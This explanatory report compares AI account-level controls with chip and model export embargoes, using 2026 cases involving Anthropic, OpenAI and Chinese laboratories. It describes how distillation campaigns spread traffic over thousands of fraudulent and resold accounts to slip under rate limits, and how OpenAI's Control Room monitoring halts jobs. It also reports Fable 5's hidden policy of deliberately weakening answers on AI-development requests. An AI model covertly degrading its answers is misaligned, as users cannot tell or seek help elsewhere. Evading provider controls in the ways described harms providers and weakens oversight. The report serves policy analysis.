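# Targeted, reversible controls and export embargoes in AI policy

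## What are the two kinds of control, and how can they be compared?

Governments and companies restrict access to artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Account-level controls limit what a particular customer can do with a model that a company runs on its own computers. The company can close the customer's account, cap the number of requests or switch off a function such as web browsing. An export embargo is a government ban on transferring AI chips, computing power or models to a whole country or class of people. AI companies use account-level controls routinely, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreigners from two models made by Anthropic. The company could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody, as Hoefer recounted in *Did the US Government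 Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

Both kinds of control act on the same supply chain but at different points, and many of their strengths and weaknesses follow from where they act.

### The chain from factory to request

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone, unlike chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates computing power highly on four properties: outsiders can detect it, because the most advanced models need thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity; a seller can refuse it to a buyer; regulators can count it; and very few companies produce it. Trained models score low on detectability and ease of measurement.

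The supply chain starts with the machines that make chips, a market dominated by five companies, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuits. The three countries' governments can therefore largely decide who builds modern chip factories. The Dutch government blocks exports of those scanners to China, which should in principle keep China from producing two- and three-nanometre chips, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. An equipment ban limits who can make new chips but does not take away existing ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an early assessment that equipment was the best place to apply export controls, because a ban on chips alone would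 push the target country to build its own factories.

According to the American Action Forum, chips designed by Nvidia made up 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Google's at 18 per cent and Amazon's at 11 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips. The US government restricts their sale by destination and by the location of the buyer's headquarters. Refusing a sale stops the buyer from adding to its stock but doesn't affect the chips it already owns.

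A developer can also rent chips in somebody else's data centre and use them over a network, which is called remote access. The data centre's owner can turn a tenant away, and since 19 November 2026 the US government can intervene too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs official permission if they know that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule aims to stop these companies from training advanced models on rented chips, and it doesn't cover small rentals.

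Training a model produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can keep the weights private or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Keeping them private stops outsiders from copying the model or retraining it to remove its safeguards. Governments could in some cases treat weights as controlled software or technology. However, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that export rules generally exempt anything in the public domain, and that officials find file transfers much harder to detect than shipments of goods.

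If the developer keeps the weights, customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The provider can shut off the API, which cuts off every customer at once, including firms that have built products on the model. It can also restrict individual accounts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options: blocking a user, keeping a list of trusted users who retain access when everyone else loses it, and setting rate limits, which cap an account's requests or output over a given period.

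The chain ends at the single request. A provider can run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous, such as the genome of a virus. The user's account stays open. The provider can also withdraw tool access, which is the model's permission to use other software, such as to run code or browse the web.

Towards the user's end of the supply chain, more companies can refuse a customer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that ASML has 100 per cent of the market for extreme ultraviolet scanners and TSMC has 90 per cent of advanced chip packaging. The three largest cloud companies share 63 per cent of their market, and the leading model company accounts for only 19 per cent of frontier model use. A user refused by one AI company can therefore try several others, while ASML is a chip factory's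 only source of these scanners.

### Things that change hands and services that continue

Once a buyer has equipment, chips or downloaded weights, the seller's consent no longer matters much. An API is a service, so access continues only while the provider allows it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains what this difference means for AI models. A developer can give people a copy of the model file, or it can keep the file and let them use the model. Once the developer shares the file, it cannot undo that decision or prevent recipients from passing the file on. If it keeps the file, it can monitor how people use the model, block those who break the rules, change the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

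Attempts to release a model file while restricting its use tend to fail. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text, so anyone who found a substitute online could use the model fully. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, calling their own proposals "largely unenforceable" for open models.

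The distinction between the two can blur. A developer can ship software with a licence key that expires, though Shevlane considers this less secure than keeping the model in-house. A model offered as a service becomes a thing if someone steals its weights. Renting out a chip turns a thing into a service, so the rule of November 2026 can reach chips that left the United States long ago. A data centre that was already serving the restricted companies has 90 days to obtain permission or face restrictions on future exports.

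### Exports, licences and embargoes

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the country, or any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

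A licence is official permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transfer that the rules do not otherwise allow. BIS notes that relatively few exports need one, and that the requirement depends on what the item can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may each review an application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disputes between departments must be resolved within 90 days of the application's registration, unless one reaches the President, who has no deadline.

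An embargo is usually a licence requirement under which officials refuse most applications. For example, everything on the US control list needs a licence to go to Cuba, as do most items not on the list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies "a general policy of denial" to most of these exports. The chip controls on China are much narrower. Before the rule of November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Chinese firms could still get some advanced chips under licence, computing power from third parties, older generations of chip technology and open-source technology. Under the new rule, BIS decides applications concerning data centres case by case. Calling the chip controls an "embargo" is therefore slightly loose, although the word does describe their effect on a buyer whose application is refused.

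### Precision, enforceability and reversibility

A control is precise to the extent that it reaches the people it is aimed at and spares everyone else. It can fail by hitting the wrong people or by missing the right ones, and reducing one error often increases the other. A ban on chip sales to a country hits its university hospitals along with its weapons laboratories, and misses a weapons laboratory that buys through a front company in a neighboring country. Blocking an account hits the colleagues who share it and misses a culprit who has a second one. Switching a model off worldwide misses nobody who was using it through the provider, but it also hits every honest user, so a low rate of misses is little evidence of precision on its own.

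Enforceability is how reliably someone can detect, stop and punish a breach. With physical goods, inspectors can follow serial numbers and visit the site. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, an opinion piece against the June 2026 order, argues that export controls work only where such physical checks are possible. It reasons that a cloud provider knows little more about a customer than an email address and an IP address, which the customer can disguise. This argument is strong for controls based on nationality but weaker for controls based on conduct, because a provider can inspect the requests themselves, while a chip's seller normally cannot see what the chip computes.

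The provider can also stop a user more easily than the state can, because it only has to refuse the next request. The state, however, can punish more severely. A criminal breach of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, whereas a provider acting alone can do little more than close the account.

Reversibility depends on whether the authority can lift a restriction and whether it can take back what it has already allowed to be sold or released. A government can lift a chip ban in a day. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule and never enforced it, although it did not formally remove the text until November 2026. But a government can't recover chips that have shipped or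 models that strangers have downloaded simply by announcing it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers chips already sold much harder to track than new production, and rates the release of autonomous AI models "almost impossible" to reverse.

A hosted model does well on both counts because its provider can restore a blocked account and close one it should never have opened. But the provider cannot recall answers the model has already given.

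### One firm, three restrictions

Suppose a provider suspects someone at a software firm in Brazil of using its model to break into other companies' networks. The November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement on advanced chips for five countries, including Brazil, so the US government can also act against the firm by restricting its access to those chips.

If the firm loses its account, everything it runs through that account stops at once, including the work of employees who did nothing wrong. The intruder can open an account under another name, use a product that another company has built on the same model, or switch to a competing provider. The intruder could also use an open-weight model, if it is good enough for the job, and no provider can switch that off.

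If the firm loses only code execution, the model can still write programs for it but can no longer run them. The intruder can copy the programs and run them on the firm's own machines, which is slower, though a competent engineer could automate much of the process. Employees who use the model for letters and translations will not notice any change.

If the firm loses access to all new chips, the break-ins can continue immediately, because its account still works and the model runs on the provider's chips. The firm also keeps the chips it has. It can buy less advanced ones that need no licence, or rent computing power, since the restriction on data centres covers companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A Chinese firm would therefore be worse off. The firm could also turn to smugglers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud computing among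 the short-term ways around chip controls. The firm does lose the chance to build a bigger cluster and train large models of its own, but the effect might take a year or more to show.

Governments impose chip bans to deny a rival the capacity to build advanced AI at all, not to catch one intruder, so the chip ban looks absurd if judged by the break-ins. The American Action Forum concludes that even denying capacity means slowing the rival down rather than stopping it. Account-level controls are designed for a model that already exists and whose users are mostly welcome.

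Sastry and colleagues argue that controls on use cannot replace controls on development. Running a single copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, so regulators will struggle to find every copy. One use can also be enough for a disaster if it produces a pathogen design that others then share. Their argument is strongest for models whose weights have leaked or are public, because the provider can no longer cut off access to them.

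The two aims sometimes overlap. BIS wrote its November 2026 rule to limit both the training and running of advanced models. A provider may also cap a customer's requests to prevent distillation, the training of another model on the answers. In that case, an account-level control limits the customer's capacity to build models.

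## How can a provider restrict one user, one rate of use or one tool?

A company that hosts its own model can respond to misuse by warning one customer or by withdrawing the model from everybody. Between these extremes, it can limit the customer's rate of use, switch off a tool or send certain requests to a weaker model. Most of these responses leave the model unchanged, so the company can impose and lift them quickly.

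### Structured access and deployment corrections

Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for offering a model as a supervised service. It combines use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, with controls that stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. Use controls can be built into the software or the sign-up procedure. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away applicants who want it for diagnosis. Turning applicants away relies on them telling the truth, but the developer can reverse that policy without retraining the model.

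OpenAI set different rules for different uses of GPT-3, an early language model. It classed some uses as generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

O'Brien and colleagues applied the same idea to emergencies. They argue that tests before release will miss some dangers and that users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. A developer therefore needs ways to restrict a model already in use, which they call deployment corrections. Their procedure, borrowed from cybersecurity teams, is to prepare, monitor, act, then restore service and learn from the incident.

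The developer does most of the work in advance, when it decides what evidence will trigger a restriction and who may order it. It also writes possible restrictions into its contracts and agrees with customers in safety-critical fields on what they will use if they lose access. In one example, the developer finds that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

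These ideas have since become ordinary practice. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that developers apply at the deployment level.

### The range of restrictions

The table runs roughly from the mildest restriction to the most severe.

| Restriction | When it takes effect | Who else it affects | How the provider lifts it |
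|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | Nobody | Nothing to lift |
| Rate limit | When the user reaches the cap | Honest customers with a lot of work | Raises the cap |
| Block on a type of request | Before the answer reaches the user | People with harmless questions on the same subject | Adjusts or retrains the classifier |
| Disabled tool | The next time the model needs the tool | Customers whose software relies on it | Switches it back on |
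| Weaker model | Before the answer reaches the user | The same people as a block, less severely | Adjusts the classifier or restores the stronger model |
| Suspended account | At the next request | Colleagues and customers who share the account | Restores the account |
| Vetted users only | At once for outsiders; applicants wait for a review | Everyone without approval | Approves more users or opens the model to all |
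| Withdrawal | At the next request from anyone | Every user | Relaunches the model |

The order is only rough because a restriction's severity depends on what the customer does with the model. For a firm that sells a browsing assistant, for example, losing web browsing would be about as severe as losing its account.

A warning takes the provider almost no effort and may be enough for someone who broke a rule by accident. But a deliberate attacker who receives one learns that the provider has noticed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security staff sometimes prefer to leave intruders undisturbed for a while to find out who they are and what they want.

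A provider can also limit functions other than tools. It can shorten the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, or reset a conversation after a set number of exchanges. It can stop customers from fine-tuning the model (retraining it for a particular task). It can also prevent the model from setting itself new sub-goals and pursuing them without further instructions. These limits can vary by user, so an outside auditor might keep the right to fine-tune a model after ordinary customers have lost it.

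### Rate limits and the problem of many accounts

A rate limit on each account slows down large jobs, but much less if the user has many accounts. Suppose a provider allows each account 500 requests a day, and someone wants a million answers from its model, perhaps to train a rival model. The job would take 2,000 days (about five and a half years) with one account, but two days with 1,000 accounts, none of which would exceed its limit.

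The provider could lower the cap to 50 requests a day. The 1,000 accounts would then need 20 days, but every honest customer's allowance would also fall by nine-tenths. Alternatively, the provider could keep the original cap, work out which accounts belong together and apply the cap to them as a group. If it linked 900 of the 1,000 accounts, the group and the 100 missed accounts could together send 50,500 requests a day, so the job would again take about 20 days. Honest customers would keep their full allowance unless they were linked by mistake.

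Even so, 20 days is only a small obstacle. To make the job take more than a year, the provider would have to link accounts until no more than five separate allowances remained. Shevlane suggested quotas as a check on this kind of copying, but how well they work depends on how well the provider knows who is behind each account.

Caps matter more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by sending one request after another. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap because customers ask for it. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and restricting them individually,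 it raises the cap again. In the meantime, honest customers without advance approval keep their access but are held to the lower cap because of what a few people did.

In the same framework, providers can also cap how many end users a model has, or how many applications other companies may build on it. None of these limits helps when a single answer can do the damage, so providers also screen what people ask.

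### How Claude Fable 5 screens requests

Screening for the worst cases has to be automatic because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, human review comes too late if the user has already received instructions for a new pathogen.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day to a small group of approved organisations. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for three subjects:

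- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and other stages of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next.
- **Biology and chemistry.** They catch most requests in these fields. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough.
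- **Distillation.** They look for requests that seem to belong to an attempt to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the user sees a notice. Someone with a harmless question still gets a competent reply, so a false alarm does less harm than it would with a refusal. The fallback withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. This design makes sense if the danger lies in what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, but it does not protect against harm that Opus 4.8's own safeguards let through.

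Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. The classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to search for security flaws, which attackers and defenders both do. Anthropic set the threshold low enough to also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this extra band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

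The margin allows for classifier errors, since a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. It also offers some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that moves the boundary only a little will release mostly harmless answers from the margin. The margin also blocks some requests from honest users, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would find this frustrating.

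At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but that figure covers all users, and presumably most of them never ask about viruses or software exploits. A biologist who used Fable 5 for research would have triggered the fallback constantly, because the classifiers covered most of biology. The average is therefore a poor measure of how precise the control is for the people most likely to encounter it.

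Anthropic can block more or fewer requests without changing the model. In June, after the US export order, it added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August. Work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology, remained off limits.

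### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a restriction that was "not visible to the user", according to its system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety. The model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

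Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it made Anthropic look hostile to science and safety. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's research. The company soon apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off and promised to make the restriction visible.

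One argument for secrecy is that a visible refusal shows an attacker where the boundary is, so they can reword the request and try again. Anthropic had defended the policy as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. But an honest user who receives a weakened answer can't tell it from the model's best effort, so they can't complain or look for help elsewhere, and they may build on the answer. Although the restriction affected very little traffic, everyone in AI research had reason to wonder whether it had affected theirs.

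Shevlane had anticipated Howard's complaint that structured access gives power to companies that have a commercial interest in who gets what. Shevlane answered that governments can regulate access to models, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children.

### Suspending an account

When a provider suspends an account, it can also make it harder for the same person to return by blocking the user's IP address or requiring users to verify their identity.

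OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, which gives some idea of how fast a provider can cut off access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, all the jobs it covers lose permission until it works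 again.

The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's own research jobs. The company says its customer services use a more centralised design and have their own procedures for taking models offline. The 35 seconds start only once a person or a program has decided to act. Finding misuse of a customer's account is likely to take much longer than stopping it.

Some misuse only becomes apparent over a whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for it. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation so far. The assessment covers whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. The user already has the answer, so this method cannot prevent the first harm,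 but it can give the provider grounds for a suspension. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

A mistaken suspension harms the customer far more than a mistaken fallback to a weaker model, and restoring the account does not bring back the lost working time.

### Opening a model to vetted users only

A provider can also restrict everyone by default and exempt people it has checked. This suits cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may send the same request and the provider can tell them apart only by knowing who they are.

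Anthropic and OpenAI initially restricted access in different ways. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and the makers of critical software. OpenAI wanted many more defenders to have access and relied on identity checks. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February with automated checks for individuals, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* recounts. In April OpenAI added further tiers and a model that refuses fewer security requests.

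In June, the Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, which answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 passes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also announced a programme that would give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards, so approval in one field does not give access in the other.

OpenAI offers two tiers of vetted access under the name Daybreak. As of late November 2026, it recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for research into vulnerabilities, and individuals cannot apply for it. More capable models require a higher tier. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has approval for Red. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber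 requires a further, separate approval.

After OpenAI approves an organisation for Daybreak, an administrator still has to enable it for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to switch it on for the request. The rest of the organisation's traffic stays under the ordinary safeguards. Paying OpenAI more does not guarantee approval, and customers may not resell the access or build it into products for others.

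The contract terms appear in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application form. Applicants describe their work, and the person applying shows a government identity document. OpenAI approves specific organisation numbers, API keys and user names, and the customer is responsible for everything done with them. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A customer who breaks the terms must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI.

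These terms let OpenAI reverse an approval easily, and they give customers a strong reason to watch their own staff. But vetting is slower than a classifier, and it shuts out competent defenders who have not applied or cannot document their work. It can also approve the wrong person. OpenAI says on the form that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

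### Withdrawing the model

Restricting a model to approved users can still be too risky. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters fail against a new type of attack, and its model gives instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

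A provider can withdraw a model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or refuse to bring it back until an independent reviewer agrees. It can also destroy the weights, the only one of these steps it cannot reverse without retraining the model.

Withdrawal is easiest soon after launch. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on them. Later, withdrawal can break other companies' products and, in some industries, put lives at risk. Customers may then switch to a competitor, which gives the provider a reason to hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on substitutes beforehand, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators.

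### Hosting, logs and identity

A provider can impose any of these restrictions only if it controls the machines that run the model. To restrict the right person, it also needs records of what users do and some knowledge of who they are. Two common commercial arrangements make these conditions harder to meet.

Many customers use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the provider may need the cloud company's help to monitor or restrict those customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to agree on tools and emergency plans with these partners in advance. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it restored access through its own services first and promised to restore access through the three cloud services as quickly as possible.

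The cloud company may also hold the logs and the customer's billing details. Anthropic requires that all traffic on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar ability be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Identifying users is harder, because if a software firm builds a product on the model, the provider knows the firm but not necessarily the people who use the product. The provider can cut off the whole product, but it can block a single user only if the firm passes on some way to tell users apart. OpenAI avoids this problem for Daybreak by banning its use in products for outside customers.

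The other arrangement is zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers. The provider still hosts the model, and a classifier can still block a request as it comes in. But the provider can't look back over many requests, as it needs to do to spot distillation or an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. It still has the customer's name and payment details, but it can't discover that 1,000 accounts belong to the same person by comparing what they have asked.

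OpenAI handles data retention separately from vetting, so approval for Daybreak does not include zero retention. A customer that already has zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is stricter. Anthropic says that it will not train models on the stored data and that it logs every time an employee views it. Still, a law firm or hospital that cannot let anyone else store its files cannot use Anthropic's strongest models.

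## How accurate are account-level controls, and how well do they hold?

Account-level controls can miss people who misuse a model and block people who do not. AI companies publish a good deal about the misuse they have caught and much less about the customers they have blocked by mistake. Most of the detailed evidence on both comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its controls looking effective.

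### Misuse that the provider caught late

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Anthropic often acted only after the users had got much of what they wanted.

One closed account belonged to a Russian-speaking operator whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which closing the account did not recover.

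In another case, criminals got hold of a company's API key, the credential that connects its software to the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They had suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Cancelling a stolen key stops the intruder, but it also cuts off the company's own software until the company installs a new key.

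Some misuse looks innocent in any single exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 users talked to them over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Only someone who knew how the apps worked as a business could see the fraud.

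In biology, knowing exactly what a user is doing may not be enough to tell whether it is misuse. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. Its biology classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. These users were experts working on new compounds that could become either drugs or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from a region where the company does not offer it. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that only vetted users should get the strongest biological capabilities.

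These cases do not give a miss rate, because a provider can't count misuse it didn't find. Encouragingly, all the malicious hacking Anthropic found involved models other than Fable and Mythos, its most capable. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had less than three months with it in the period the report covers.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known failures of account-level control involve distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which is an ordinary technique when a company owns both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.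 The Hacker News (2026) and Fortune (2026) gave the same totals, which they took from Anthropic.

A single request in such a campaign can look like any other customer's. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because very similar requests, all aimed at the same few abilities, arrived tens of thousands of times across many accounts. It traced the accounts to particular laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

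The February bans did not end the practice. In September Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
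| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The two totals cover different laboratories and periods, and some of the increase may reflect better detection. But Moonshot and DeepSeek appear in both totals, and each used Claude far more after Anthropic had publicly accused it than in the campaigns Anthropic described in February.

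A cap on each account does little against traffic spread thinly over many accounts. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. If it spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts in its network, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many office workers send. Alibaba's traffic was easier to spot because, at its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account if it used 3,500 accounts.

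### What the accused companies say

None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Others have mostly made their case for them, and the argument became more heated in July, when it turned to a particular model.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable 5 and linked this to Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers interviewed by Shen cited a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations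 (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, disputed the accusation on the basis of timing. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, an item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes Xia as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Xia joked that this would be a Guinness world record. The count leaves out the few days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the export order took it offline, and a laboratory can also add distilled answers late in training. Still, the dates make it hard to believe that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5.

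They do much less to rebut the broader charge that Moonshot distilled Claude. Anthropic's count for Moonshot begins in May, and the forwarded requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus models, which were available earlier.

Others have since made accusations too. On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

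Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities, so the agencies' statement may rest partly on that evidence. Chinese laboratories probably used Claude on a large scale despite the ban, but how much their models benefited is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in the Chinese AI sector as a whole.

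### Resold access

The laboratories mostly reached Claude through resellers, which open accounts under false names and sell access to them. One network that Anthropic found in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When the provider closes an account, the reseller replaces it.

After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one network can serve several competing companies. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against the whole group at once.

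Account-level controls fail when a laboratory doesn't need an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through intermediaries that kept the transcripts and sold them. Closing SenseTime's own accounts would not affect this supply.

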